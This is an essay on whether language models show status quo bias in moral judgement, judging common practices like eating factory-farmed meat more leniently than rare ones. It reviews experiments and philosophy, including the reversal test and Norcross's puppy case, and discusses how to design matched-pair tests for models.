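Every model blamed people more for omitting a common precaution than a rare one. The average effect was 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the human effect, but the models differed a good deal. When the models played characters, the effect was 6.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is inside the human confidence interval, and 7.4 for Mistral Medium. GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1 had very large effects, which raised the average.

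Arbel is mainly interested in which of the two effects is larger. Legal textbooks say that costs should matter more than custom, so a model that had only memorised them should respond mostly to cost. The models responded more to commonness, as people do, and he takes this as a sign that they learned from how ordinary people talk about blame. The evidence for this is weaker when the models don't play characters, because the two effects are then fairly close. That condition is also the nearest to what someone gets when they ask a chatbot for its opinion.

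The size of the effect also needs some caution, because the score combines a verdict with a level of confidence. A respondent who switches from a confident "not negligent" to a confident "negligent" moves much further on it than one who makes the same switch hesitantly. If the models were more confident than Jaeger's participants, the measured effect would be larger for them even if commonness changed no more of their verdicts.

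### Why each case needs a fresh session

Arbel presented each case in a new session, so the model had no record of earlier cases. A model that sees the 90% version and then the 10% version in one conversation can compare them. It might repeat its first verdict for consistency, which would hide the effect, or it might infer that the researcher expects the percentage to matter and exaggerate its response. Separate sessions are easy to run through an API, because each request can contain only the prompt.

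Jaeger's participants, by contrast, remembered the earlier cases when they reached the later ones, which is another reason to interpret the difference in size between the human effect and the models' cautiously.

Even in separate sessions, any reader, human or model, can infer that a short story includes the figure 90% for a reason. Repeating a request shows how reliably one model responds to those stories, but it isn't equivalent to sampling thousands of different people. The effect in Arbel's data is too consistent for chance to be a serious explanation, but it comes from four accident scenarios. Asking about them another thousand times wouldn't show whether the same thing happens with meat or cheap clothes.

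### Negligence and moral wrongness

The bigger obstacle to applying this result to contested practices is that negligence depends partly on custom. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person, and common behaviour is relevant to what a reasonable person would do. In a passage that Arbel quotes, the US Supreme Court wrote in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but it added that custom doesn't settle the matter. A model that ignored the 90% figure would therefore be making a legal mistake, but how much weight the figure should get is an open question.

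The frequency of a precaution also provides other information. If nine in ten shopkeepers salt the pavement, salting is probably practical, a shopkeeper who didn't salt probably knew about it, and her customers probably relied on it, all of which make her more blameworthy. The popularity of factory-farmed chicken provides no comparable evidence about how much the chickens suffer. It may affect how much to blame someone who has never thought about the issue, but whether that justifies a milder verdict is a separate question.

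In the human results, commonness affected judgements of negligence much more than moral judgements. It moved judgements of negligence by about a quarter of the scale in Jaeger's experiment, but moved people's own moral judgements by at most 6% of the scale in the experiments by Deutchman and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the percentages and procedures differed, but the gap is wide enough that it is unsafe to assume models would show an 8-point effect on questions of right and wrong.

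Researchers can also mistake an effect of approval for an effect of frequency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on ethical dilemmas in which a narrator describes something they did. In one version of the prompts, the narrator adds a sentence such as "My friends agree I wasn't wrong". From this sentence, the model learns that a few people who know the narrator approve, but not how many people behave the same way. A model might judge the narrator more leniently because it defers to the user, even if it is no more lenient towards common practices. Adding "most people do this, and most of them think it's wrong" to a prompt would separate the two effects.

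### Asking models what people do and what is right

Models also make their own predictions about how people behave, whether or not a prompt supplies a percentage. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared these predictions with moral verdicts in six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each story, someone witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the culprit, from stranger to family member, using four levels for each. They then asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. With different crimes and wordings, this made 1,296 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

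The models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases, and that they would report about as often themselves. But they predicted that people would report only about half the time. In one story, a burglar turns out to be the witness's best friend. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because the crime was serious, but that people wouldn't do it because they would feel torn by loyalty.

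These models' moral verdicts therefore aren't just forecasts of what people will do, which counts against the crudest version of the suspected bias. The finding doesn't contradict Arbel's result, because the researchers never told the models how many people report crimes and so couldn't measure the effect of changing that number. The forecasts may also be wrong, since the researchers didn't compare them with how often real witnesses report crimes.

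A model's values may affect its estimate of how common a practice is. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that when models give an example or a value for a concept, their answers shift from what is statistically likely towards what is ideal, even for new concepts introduced in the prompt. A model that judges a practice harshly might therefore underestimate how many people engage in it. If a researcher asks a model how common various practices are, and then finds that it is more lenient towards those it calls common, its moral judgements could have influenced its estimates. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating a randomly assigned frequency in the prompt.

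Reporting a burglar is also an easy case in one respect, because most people agree that it's right even if many wouldn't do it, so a model can learn the difference between what people approve of and what they do from what they write. Factory-farmed meat is a harder case because most people eat it and most see nothing wrong with it. A model that followed majority behaviour and one that followed majority opinion would both call it acceptable, and asking the three questions separately wouldn't reveal which the model was following, or whether it had weighed the arguments at all.

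## When commonness is a good reason, and the reversal test

Suppose a model judges the buyer of a sweatshop shirt more mildly after reading that nine in ten of her neighbours buy such shirts. Calling this a bias requires an argument:

1. How many people do something is not in itself a moral feature of doing it.
2. Two cases with the same moral features deserve the same moral judgement.
3. So anyone who judges two cases differently, when they differ only in how many people do the thing, is making a mistake.

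The argument does not show which judgement is mistaken. The model may be too lenient when the purchase is common or too harsh when it is rare.

Few people reject the second premise. The first is supported by the case of a seamstress who works fourteen hours a day behind a locked fire door. If another town starts buying her shirts, her day gets no shorter and the door stays locked. A moral relativist, who thinks right and wrong depend on what a society accepts, might object, but acceptance is different from frequency. Skipping an election is legal and common, as Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, and many people still feel obliged to vote.

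The weak point is the phrase "differ only in". When a researcher changes how common a practice is said to be, readers can reasonably infer other changes, some of which matter morally.

### Custom as evidence

If millions of people have done something for generations and found it acceptable, that is some evidence that it is acceptable. In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (Holmes, 1903), the Supreme Court treated custom as evidence, but not as decisive. A Texas railway had sent a brakeman onto the icy roofs of some freight cars, and he fell between them when the train stopped with a jerk. The company wanted its liability to depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. Holmes rejected this, writing that the duty is "fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually meet it. Freight trains normally bump and jerk, but a crew that knows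 a man is standing on ice may have a duty to stop gently.

The judge Learned Hand applied the rule to an entire trade. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the US east coast passed a safe harbour and met a gale, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning, but the masters' private radios weren't working and the tugs' owner had supplied none. Only one company in the business equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what most owners did. Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable in *The T.J. Hooper*. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

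The value of custom as evidence depends on who considered the question and what they stood to gain. Tug owners saved money by not buying radios. Slavery was common in much of the world for thousands of years, but the people whose acceptance kept it going were mostly not enslaved themselves. People who eat factory-farmed chicken get a cheap meal, and many have never looked into how the birds live.

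The evidence is even less useful to a model that already knows the arguments. Hearing that most people in an office think a bridge is safe helps someone who knows nothing about the bridge, but adds little for an engineer who has inspected it. A model has read a great deal about factory farming, so learning that 90% of people in an invented town eat factory-farmed meat should hardly change its view of whether eating it is wrong.

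### Reliance, cost and blame

Common practices also create expectations. In Britain, someone who drives on the right endangers people who expect her to keep left. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, imagines a genie who offers Parliament a free switch to the right. The signs would reverse themselves, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. He thinks many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. Driving on the left is just as common before this switch, so the reason for keeping to it must have come from the danger and expense of changing.

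Even reasonable expectations don't always justify continuing a practice, because the people who relied on it can sometimes be compensated instead. British army officers once bought their commissions and counted on selling them when they retired. When the government abolished the system in 1871, it compensated the officers.

A practice can also become harder to avoid as it spreads. In parts of China where most families bound their daughters' feet, a girl with unbound feet could have trouble finding a husband, so a mother who refused risked her daughter's future. Reformers reduced this risk by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The risk made it unfair to demand much of one mother acting alone, but it didn't make the binding any less harmful to the girl. Similarly, if nine in ten shirts in a town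 come from bad factories, a shopper may struggle to find any others. A researcher can remove this difference in difficulty by adding to both versions of the story that the shop next door sells a shirt from a decent factory at the same price.

Commonness can also reduce blame while leaving an action just as wrong. Whether an action is wrong depends on the reasons against it, but how much blame a person deserves also depends on what she knew and how hard it would have been for her to act otherwise. A teacher who caned a boy in England in 1950 hurt him as much as a teacher would today. But her own teachers had probably caned her classmates, and perhaps none of her colleagues questioned the practice. Today's teacher would be breaking the law and ignoring objections that everyone in the profession has heard. It's consistent to say that both acted wrongly and that the 1950 teacher deserves less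 blame.

This excuse weakens once a person has heard the objection. A slave trader who had read the abolitionists' pamphlets couldn't say the question had never occurred to him. The same applies to a user who asks a chatbot whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, since she has already begun to think about it.

Researchers therefore need to ask about wrongness and blame separately, because a question like "How bad is what she did?" could refer to either. If a model's blame ratings fall as a practice becomes more common but its wrongness ratings stay the same, that pattern may reflect a reasonable distinction between the two.

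### When the number of people changes the harm

Some actions are harmless when a few people do them and disastrous when many do. Levine and colleagues call these threshold problems. In one of their stories, twenty holidaymakers are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook becomes available. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He knows from talking to the others that none of them will, so his using it will do no damage.

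In one version, the others are happy with the fish they have. In the other, they all want to use the hook but don't because they worry about the lake. The 608 participants read this story or a similar one about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. In the first version, 76% found the action acceptable, compared with only 44% in the second, although its actual consequences were the same.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference by universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" are important. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. In their mathematical model:

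chance of judging the action acceptable = 1 ÷ (1 + e^[*τ* × (*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*])

*U*(0) is how well things go for the group if nobody does it, and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all *n* people who want to do it do so. *τ* is how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgement, and *β* is a general leaning towards or against acceptance. With illustrative values of 1 for *τ* and −1 for *β*, the chance of acceptance is 73% when the two outcomes are equally good and 27% when the group would be two units worse off if all *n* people did it.

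Participants might instead have disapproved of John because they saw nineteen people holding back as a social norm, which he broke. A further experiment with 250 participants kept the neighbours' behaviour the same in both versions. All the neighbours would have been interested in the hook but were committed to traditional fishing, and none knew of any danger to the fish. The versions differed only in whether heavy use would destroy the fish population. When it would, 51% of participants found John's use of the hook acceptable, compared with 93% when it wouldn't, so a norm against the hook can't explain the difference.

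Not everyone reasons this way. In another study, participants judged several versions of the case that differed in how many people were interested. Of these participants, 55% always found John's action acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers between versions, and their approval fell most when the number of interested people passed the point at which the fish would suffer.

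These experiments varied how many people wanted to use the hook, while a commonness experiment varies how many people actually do something. But the same reasoning can make a common practice look worse than a rare one. One can of hairspray containing chlorofluorocarbons did no noticeable damage, but so many people used hairspray, refrigerators and other products containing them that the ozone layer thinned and governments banned the chemicals.

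A model that reasons like this might judge frequent flying more harshly in a country where everybody wants to fly often. If it also excuses behaviour because it is common, the two tendencies could cancel out. A researcher who found no net effect might wrongly conclude that commonness had no influence on how the model judged flying.

The harm of factory-farmed chicken, by contrast, is roughly like that of littering, which Levine and colleagues describe as an aggregation problem, in which each piece of litter adds the same amount of harm. Each bird in a crowded shed has about as bad a life whether the country has a thousand such sheds or ten thousand. The total harm grows as the practice spreads, but the harm from one person's meal stays the same.

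### The reversal test

People who defend a common practice can usually find some reason of this kind, and so can a language model. It is harder to tell whether the reason explains their judgement or whether they would defend any existing arrangement. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check. It considers people who oppose raising human intelligence by genetic engineering, even by a medically safe method, because they expect bad consequences overall. Most of these people would presumably deny that safely lowering intelligence would have good consequences. That would commit them to thinking that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord argue that people who think this owe an explanation of why the present level is so good. If they have none, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

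If *V*(*x*) is how good the consequences are at the present level *x*, and *d* is a small change, such a person believes both of these:

- *V*(*x* − *d*) < *V*(*x*)
- *V*(*x* + *d*) < *V*(*x*)

A level is a local optimum if a small change in either direction would make things worse. On a graph, it is the top of a hill. Most points on a hilly graph lie on slopes, where a small step in one direction leads upwards, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were at a top.

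The test is easy to apply to the amount of meat that people in a country eat. Suppose the average is 80 kg a year, and a model judges that reducing it to 75 kg would be bad overall because people would enjoy their meals less and farmers would lose income. The researcher then asks about an increase to 85 kg. If the model favours the increase, it passes the test, because both answers favour more meat. If it opposes the increase because more animals would suffer, its answers need a reason why enjoyment and income outweigh suffering between 75 and 80 kg but not between 80 and 85. Perhaps each extra kilogram gives less pleasure than the one before, so that at some point the suffering outweighs it. But that only shows that there is a best level, and the model would still need a reason to put it at 80 kg.

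Someone who wants everybody to stop eating meat also passes, since she would welcome the reduction. Passing the test shows only that a person isn't defending the present level as the best one, so two people who disagree completely can both pass. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he opposes genetic enhancement but also seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics, which had misgivings about much longer lives, didn't want shorter ones, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal.

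A researcher can also change the stated present level. One session would describe a country where people eat 80 kg, and another would describe an otherwise identical country where they eat 60 kg. A model that defends 80 kg in the first and 60 kg in the second is probably following whatever level exists. Similarly, Nebel treats it as a sign of status quo bias if people would lose their preference on learning that the outcome they favoured wasn't the status quo.

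The reversal test should use small changes. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less decisive for large ones, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. For example, someone can believe that the best amount of meat lies somewhere between none and 160 kg without showing status quo bias.

The test also concerns only the consequences of changing a quantity, so it can't settle whether killing a pig for food violates the pig's rights. A person who opposes both a tax on meat and a subsidy for it may think that governments should leave people's diets alone, in which case she isn't claiming that 80 kg is best. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

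### Defending the present level

Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to answer the reversal test, one of which is to argue that the present level is the result of adaptation. This argument works well for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because evolution would have selected against a much worse ratio. For it to work for another trait, the trait must play the same role today as it did for our distant ancestors, with the same trade-offs. Evolution must also have had time to find the best level, and what helped people reproduce must also be what makes lives go well. The argument fails for a taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when sweets are plentiful.

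The argument that humans evolved to eat meat also fails to justify eating 80 kg of it. Our evolutionary history may show that people can thrive on some meat, but not that this amount suits people who sit at desks, and evolution didn't select for the welfare of chickens.

The adaptation could instead be cultural. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, challenges Bostrom and Ord by exploring what wisdom a preference for the status quo may contain. Cooks have had generations to learn which dishes are cheap, filling and safe. But defending the present amount of meat this way would require showing that the custom developed in response to the harm in dispute. A cook stops making a dish that makes diners ill, but may never find out that the chicken suffered in a shed fifty miles away.

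Another defence is that change would cost too much. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch. This defence doesn't require the present level to be the best one, but the change must cost more than its lasting benefit is worth. Suppose moving from 80 to 75 kg would cost a country $5 billion in closed farms and retraining, and bring benefits worth $1 billion a year. The change would pay for itself in five years. The cost would be lower if farmers could wait for their old sheds to wear out.

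Bostrom and Ord give an example in which this defence works. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings, and would gain nothing obvious in return. Keeping the present average height would then be reasonable.

The third defence is that change is risky. A change might have unforeseen bad effects, but it might also have unforeseen good ones, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour keeping the current practice. The defender has to show that the expected losses from change exceed the expected gains, and has to count the risks of leaving things as they are, such as the chance that a dangerous strain of flu will spread through crowded poultry sheds.

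### The double reversal test

Judgements about costs and risks are partly intuitive, so status quo bias can affect them too. Bostrom and Ord therefore designed a second test, which they explain with a story:

1. A chemical gets into the water supply and can't be removed. It will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount. Should people take it? Presumably yes.
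2. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Should they poison the water to prevent this? Surely not.
3. If they are right to accept the higher level then, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no chemical ever gets into the water.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo". In the first step, keeping the present level of intelligence requires action. In the second, the level rises if no one acts. Someone who refuses to poison the water has already taken the costs and risks of higher intelligence into account, so she can't easily use them as objections to the therapy.

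A version about meat could begin with a fall in the price of animal feed that would raise meat consumption from 80 to 85 kg. The government responds by teaching canteen cooks to make better vegetable dishes, and consumption stays at 80 kg. Years later, feed returns to its old price. Because people have come to like the dishes, consumption will now fall to 75 kg. Should the government withdraw the dishes to keep it at 80 kg? Anyone who approved of introducing them and opposes withdrawing them has a strong reason to support introducing them today, even without a change in the price of feed.

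But the story can also be told in the opposite direction. Suppose a poultry disease threatens to cut consumption to 75 kg, and the government keeps it at 80 by helping farmers breed hardier chickens. When the disease dies out, consumption will rise to 85. Should the government destroy the new breed? If a model approved of the breeding programme and answers no to this question, its answers give a strong reason to favour more meat. If it gave the corresponding answers in the canteen story, those give a strong reason to favour less.

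Such a pair of answers probably reflects omission bias, since both favour doing nothing at the end of the story. Intelligence doesn't raise the same problem, because hardly anyone would approve of a treatment that permanently lowered it to cancel out a natural rise. For meat, a researcher needs to tell the story in both directions before drawing any conclusion.

### Valuing what already exists

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for the status quo. Nebel doesn't require the preference to be inappropriate. He defines the bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and he argues that this tendency is sometimes fully rational. Someone who reserves the word "bias" for mistakes could accept this argument and say that Nebel has found a good reason for some of these preferences.

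In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. One ground for this bias is that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. A person may also value something because of her own relation to it, and Cohen adds that some things must be accepted as given.

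Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family, and Job later receives ten new children. Job still has reason to regret the loss of the first ones, however good the new ones are.

Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, shows how this preference could be weighed against other values. An existing thing gets some extra weight, and a replacement is justified only if:

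value of the new thing − value of the old thing > extra weight of the old thing

If a statue has a value of 100 and an extra weight of 10, a new statue worth 105 wouldn't justify destroying it, but one worth 120 would. A defender of the present level of intelligence, or of meat eating, could therefore answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage a valuable way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of change could still outweigh the loss.

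Critics doubt that the extra weight is needed. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of the examples make sense if a thing's historical significance is part of its value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that people's judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value.

Nebel includes practices and traditions among the things that can deserve preservation, so the argument isn't limited to statues. But it protects only what is valuable, which excludes harmful traditions such as foot-binding. He accepts that when the status quo involves injustice or harm, keeping it preserves something bad. Cohen's principle can't settle the dispute over factory farming, because people disagree about whether the practice is acceptable at all. It offers better support for the family lunch at which people eat the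 chicken, and the family could keep that custom while buying from a better farm. Bader also asks whether there is extra reason to destroy existing bad things, just as there is extra reason to protect existing good ones, a question Cohen left unanswered.

Even where the principle protects a practice, it does not justify judging that practice more leniently because it is common. A festival that only one village celebrates exists just as much as Christmas does, so if both are valuable, both qualify for protection.

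Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that Cohen's principle has odd results for things that have already changed. If All Souls College in Oxford became a Christian rock label, and the change could be undone, Cohen's principle would give some reason to preserve the label and none to restore the college. Nebel prefers a narrower principle that protects only valuable beings or things whose lives can go well or badly. This would arguably cover a chicken but not the custom of eating chicken for lunch.

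## Finding practices of similar moral weight

A model has already learned from its training data how common eating pork is, so researchers can't learn much by giving a different figure in the prompt. They can instead use a matched pair of practices, one common and one rare, chosen to be alike in every feature agreed to matter morally. If the two really are alike and the model judges the common one more mildly, it has treated like cases differently.

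The legal scholar Westen argues that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty, because we need outside values to determine which cases are alike, and once we have those values the principle adds nothing. For example, comparing the weight, price and colour of pork and dog meat doesn't establish whether eating them is morally alike. A reply, *In Defense of Equality*, accepts that the principle is insufficient alone but maintains that we need it to show that differences in treatment matter. On this view, if a model judges eating pork and eating dog differently, there should be a reason for the difference. Whether that reason is good enough is a moral question that collecting more answers from the model won't settle.

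If a model judges two well-matched practices differently, the match also doesn't show which verdict is wrong. A writer for the Prindle Institute argues that to be consistent we must either accept eating both dogs and farm animals or reject both, and he accepts both.

### Fred's puppies

The best-known matched pair comes from *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross, 2004). In its imagined case, the police find twenty-six puppies in small wire cages in Fred's basement. Fred has cut off their noses and paws without anaesthetic, and he butchers each one after twenty-six weeks. He explains that a car accident destroyed the gland that made cocoamone, the hormone he needs to taste chocolate. Puppies' brains contain cocoamone after months of suffering, and one puppy supplies him for a week. He takes no pleasure in their pain and would gladly use another method if one existed.

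Norcross expects nearly everyone to condemn Fred. He then argues:

1. If it's wrong to torture puppies for the pleasure of eating, it's wrong to support factory farming.
2. It is wrong to torture puppies for the pleasure of eating.
3. So it's wrong to support factory farming.

Someone who is sure that factory farming is acceptable can keep premise 1 and reverse the argument, concluding that torturing the puppies isn't wrong either. Norcross calls this the Texan's modus tollens, and says that some of his audiences have responded this way, attributing their reluctance to raise puppies for food to mere sentiment.

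A test for status quo bias needs only premise 1, the claim that the two practices match. A model can condemn both Fred and the meat buyer, or excuse both, and be consistent with that premise. Only condemning Fred while excusing the buyer needs an explanation.

Norcross rules out two easy explanations for why we judge Fred more harshly than people who buy meat. Fred tortures the puppies himself, but we would think no better of him if he paid someone else to do it. Many shoppers don't know how farms treat animals, so Norcross limits his claim to those who do.

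### Replies to Norcross

One reply is that Fred intends the suffering, because it produces the hormone, while the meat buyer merely foresees it as a by-product of cheap farming. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm but wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. Norcross answers that the doctrine also requires a good effect that outweighs the harm, which he thinks meat fails to provide. He also changes the story so that the hormone forms only when someone forces drain cleaner down a conscious puppy's throat. The suffering is now a side effect, and Fred seems no better. A researcher who worries about the difference between intended and foreseen suffering can use this version.

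Another reply is that Fred could save his puppies by stopping, whereas one shopper can't change a huge industry. Norcross supposes that the chicken industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and that each of them eats 25 chickens a year. One person's chance of tipping the balance is then 1 in 10,000, but tipping it spares 250,000 chickens a year:

1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 chickens a year

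That is the same expected number as if the industry responded to each customer separately.

Budolfson (2018) rejects this kind of calculation in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more only if sales passed 18,000. One customer's chance of causing that is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is far less than one extra shirt.

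Actual chicken markets seem more responsive than Richard. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate that farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens if Americans bought a million more. On that estimate, the expected effect of each of those purchases averages 0.76 of a chicken. An ordinary shopper usually has no reason to think her purchase has far less effect than average, though a shop worker who knows exactly when her store reorders might.

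Harris and Galvin (2012) describe a chicken sandwich that a restaurant is about to throw away at closing time. In *Puppies, Pigs, and Potency* (2012), Norcross concedes that if eating the sandwich changes nothing, animal suffering gives no reason not to eat it, though he thinks such cases are rare. A researcher can avoid the issue by having both users buy meat from equally large industries. Norcross's 2004 paper includes a story that nearly does this, in which a restaurant in Alabama serves cocoamone from an industry too big for one diner to affect.

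The reply about companion animals is the hardest to rule out by changing the story. Norcross reports that before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested to the South Korean government about its treatment of dogs and cats raised for food, but did not protest against factory farms in England. He argues that if people's sympathy determines how much an animal matters, Fred would have done nothing terrible if he had lived in South Korea.

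*Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015) offers a better defense of the appeal to relationships. Delon argues that what we owe an animal can depend on its relations with people as well as on its mental capacities. Philosophers distinguish agent-relative reasons, which bind only particular people, from agent-neutral reasons, which bind everyone. Delon has an agent-relative reason to care for his cat because he adopted her, which gives him duties to her that a stranger lacks. He wants to show that some relations, such as vulnerability, can also give reasons to everyone. But vulnerability doesn't obviously separate dogs from pigs, since a pig in a crate is at least as vulnerable to people as a dog is. Norcross's story also doesn't give Fred's puppies an owner who loves them.

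People can have special concern for dogs without caring less about pigs. Rollin (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality and animal ethics* that companion animals are the only ones people can now treat with unrestricted moral concern, because society exploits the others. He wants that treatment to become a model for animal ethics.

The last reply is that humans matter far more than any animal, perhaps because they can reason. This doesn't challenge premise 1, because puppies and pigs are both animals, so it helps only someone who wants to excuse Fred as well. Another well-known difficulty is that some humans, such as infants and people with severe dementia, can't reason in the required way. Some philosophers answer that moral status depends on the normal capacity of the species. Norcross compares this to Saint Peter sending an innocent Gandhi to hell because the other four male defendants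 are guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, no existing theory fully explains why all such humans, but not most animals, have full moral status. A researcher would therefore do well not to match a harm to garment workers with a harm to dogs.

### Commonness in disguise

To test whether a reply depends on how common a practice is, we can imagine a country where people farm dogs in crates and keep pigs as pets. The distinctions between intended and foreseen harm and between humans and animals apply there just as they do here. The argument from companionship would favor pigs there instead of dogs.

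The First Things article *why you shouldnt eat dogs* (2013) argues that people from places where dogs are companions and not food must never eat dog, even abroad. It permits them to eat cats, which are companions in many of the same places. The relationship between dogs and people may contribute to the rule against eating dogs, but local custom determines who must follow it.

Showing that an argument would support the opposite practice if customs were reversed doesn't refute it. Other people driving on the left is a good reason to drive on the left, even though the same reasoning would favor the right if they drove on the right. But anyone who argues that dogs deserve protection because they are companions needs to explain why people's affection for their own dogs should protect a dog that nobody keeps.

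The argument about one buyer's effect also depends on commonness, because an industry is large only if many people buy from it. This is a factual claim about how markets respond, and researchers can check it. Harris and Galvin appeal to commonness more directly. They point out that people constantly risk great harm for small benefits, as when they risk a fatal crash by driving to get coffee, and that it isn't clear they are responsible for doing so. Norcross answers that when we commonly do something without finding it problematic, that gives "no reason whatsoever" to think it unproblematic, and he mentions the denial of the vote to women. He goes further than the judges in the railway and tugboat cases, who accepted custom as some evidence.

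In *Meat Eating and Moral Responsibility*, Abbate (2020) openly appeals to how common meat eating is. She argues that meat eaters have a "cultural excuse" because they act under social pressure and from deep habit, while a puppy torturer defies the norms around him. Her argument is about blame, so it is compatible with meat eaters and the puppy torturer both acting wrongly.

### Pigs and dogs, feature by feature

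Fred's case is useful for argument but too strange for an everyday test, because users don't ask chatbots for help with cocoamone. Pork and dog meat make a more natural pair. The table lists the features someone might use to distinguish them.

| Feature | Pig and dog compared | Does it matter morally? | Does it follow from frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | Both can suffer | Agreed | No |
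| Treatment | The prompt can make it identical | Agreed | Partly, since mass demand supports intensive farms |
| Purpose | A meal in both cases | Agreed | No |
| Alternatives | The prompt can offer the same ones | Agreed | Partly, since shops stock what sells |
| Legality | Differs between countries | Disputed | Often |
| Relationship | More dogs than pigs are pets | Disputed | Largely |
| Familiarity | Pork is more familiar in most places | Hardly anyone says so | Yes |

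A *Vet ethics* column in The Veterinarian answers the claim that dogs are intelligent and emotional by pointing out that pigs are too, and that pigs can bond with people. It also notes that not every dog is a pet, and that a farm can raise one lamb as a pet and another for slaughter.

People agree that how farm animals are treated matters, but they disagree about how much. Spelman (2020) argues in *Against Eating Humanely Raised Meat* that Norcross's approach rules out humanely raised meat as well as factory-farmed meat. A researcher can avoid that dispute by describing two farms that treat their animals equally badly or equally well.

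Legality is not independent of how common a practice is, since in the United States eating dogs and cats was already rare when it was banned. The Prindle Institute reports that Jeff Denham, who sponsored the federal ban on dog and cat meat, admitted that Americans didn't eat much of either. He presented the ban partly as a show of unity with countries that already had one. A ban on pork would take away a food that millions of people regularly eat, and it would have little chance of passing.

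### Controlling for what commonness causes

Researchers normally try to hold constant everything except the feature they are studying. When some of the other features result from how common a practice is, holding them constant can remove part of the bias the researchers want to measure.

Suppose a model adds a moral caveat to 60 of 100 dog recipes and 10 of 100 pork recipes. The researcher then adds to every prompt that the meat is legal and that the animal was nobody's pet. Caveats on dog recipes fall to 30 while those on pork stay at 10, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 20. The lost 30 points may have reflected reasonable concerns about crime and stolen pets rather than bias. But perhaps the model treats legality as a sign that a practice is normal, and dog meat is illegal in many places only because few people there want to eat it. In that case, the control has removed part of the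 effect of commonness that the researcher is trying to measure.

Statisticians call a feature on such a route a mediator. A researcher can report the gap with and without the control. The 50-point gap is the one users encounter, and the 20-point gap is what remains after controlling for law and ownership. Neither number is the size of the bias, since the larger may include differences that have good reasons behind them and the smaller may leave out some of the bias.

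Researchers can also vary whether each meat is legal. If the model objects to illegal dog meat much more than to legal dog meat, but hardly distinguishes illegal pork from legal pork, then respect for the law doesn't explain its answers very well.

Familiarity is different because a researcher can't equalise it. Models have learned from more pork recipes than dog recipes, and a prompt can't change that. Even if it could, dog meat would become as ordinary to the model as pork, leaving no difference in commonness to study.

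### Four ways to match

The simplest method is to list the features that matter and choose practices that match on all of them. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a version of this method to study whether models act on their own moral judgements. Many of its scenarios are paired with another that has the same level of harm but involves a different moral norm, and a model that didn't write the scenarios rates the harm. Listing the features makes the researcher's assumptions visible, but the list leaves out any feature the researcher didn't think of. A model that rates harm may also share the bias being tested, as may a model used as a judge.

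Researchers can instead ask people who don't know the study's purpose to rate moral weight. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied whether models judge moral matters with the same internal parts they use for manners, prudence and taste. Five annotators rated 242 pairs of short phrases without knowing the hypothesis or whether each pair was meant to be about morality or another norm. The researchers had decided beforehand to keep a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which phrase was better and on whether the difference was moral, and if the typical moral rating was high enough for a moral pair or low enough for a pair about another norm. They kept 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 for moral content and the other pairs averaged 0.2.

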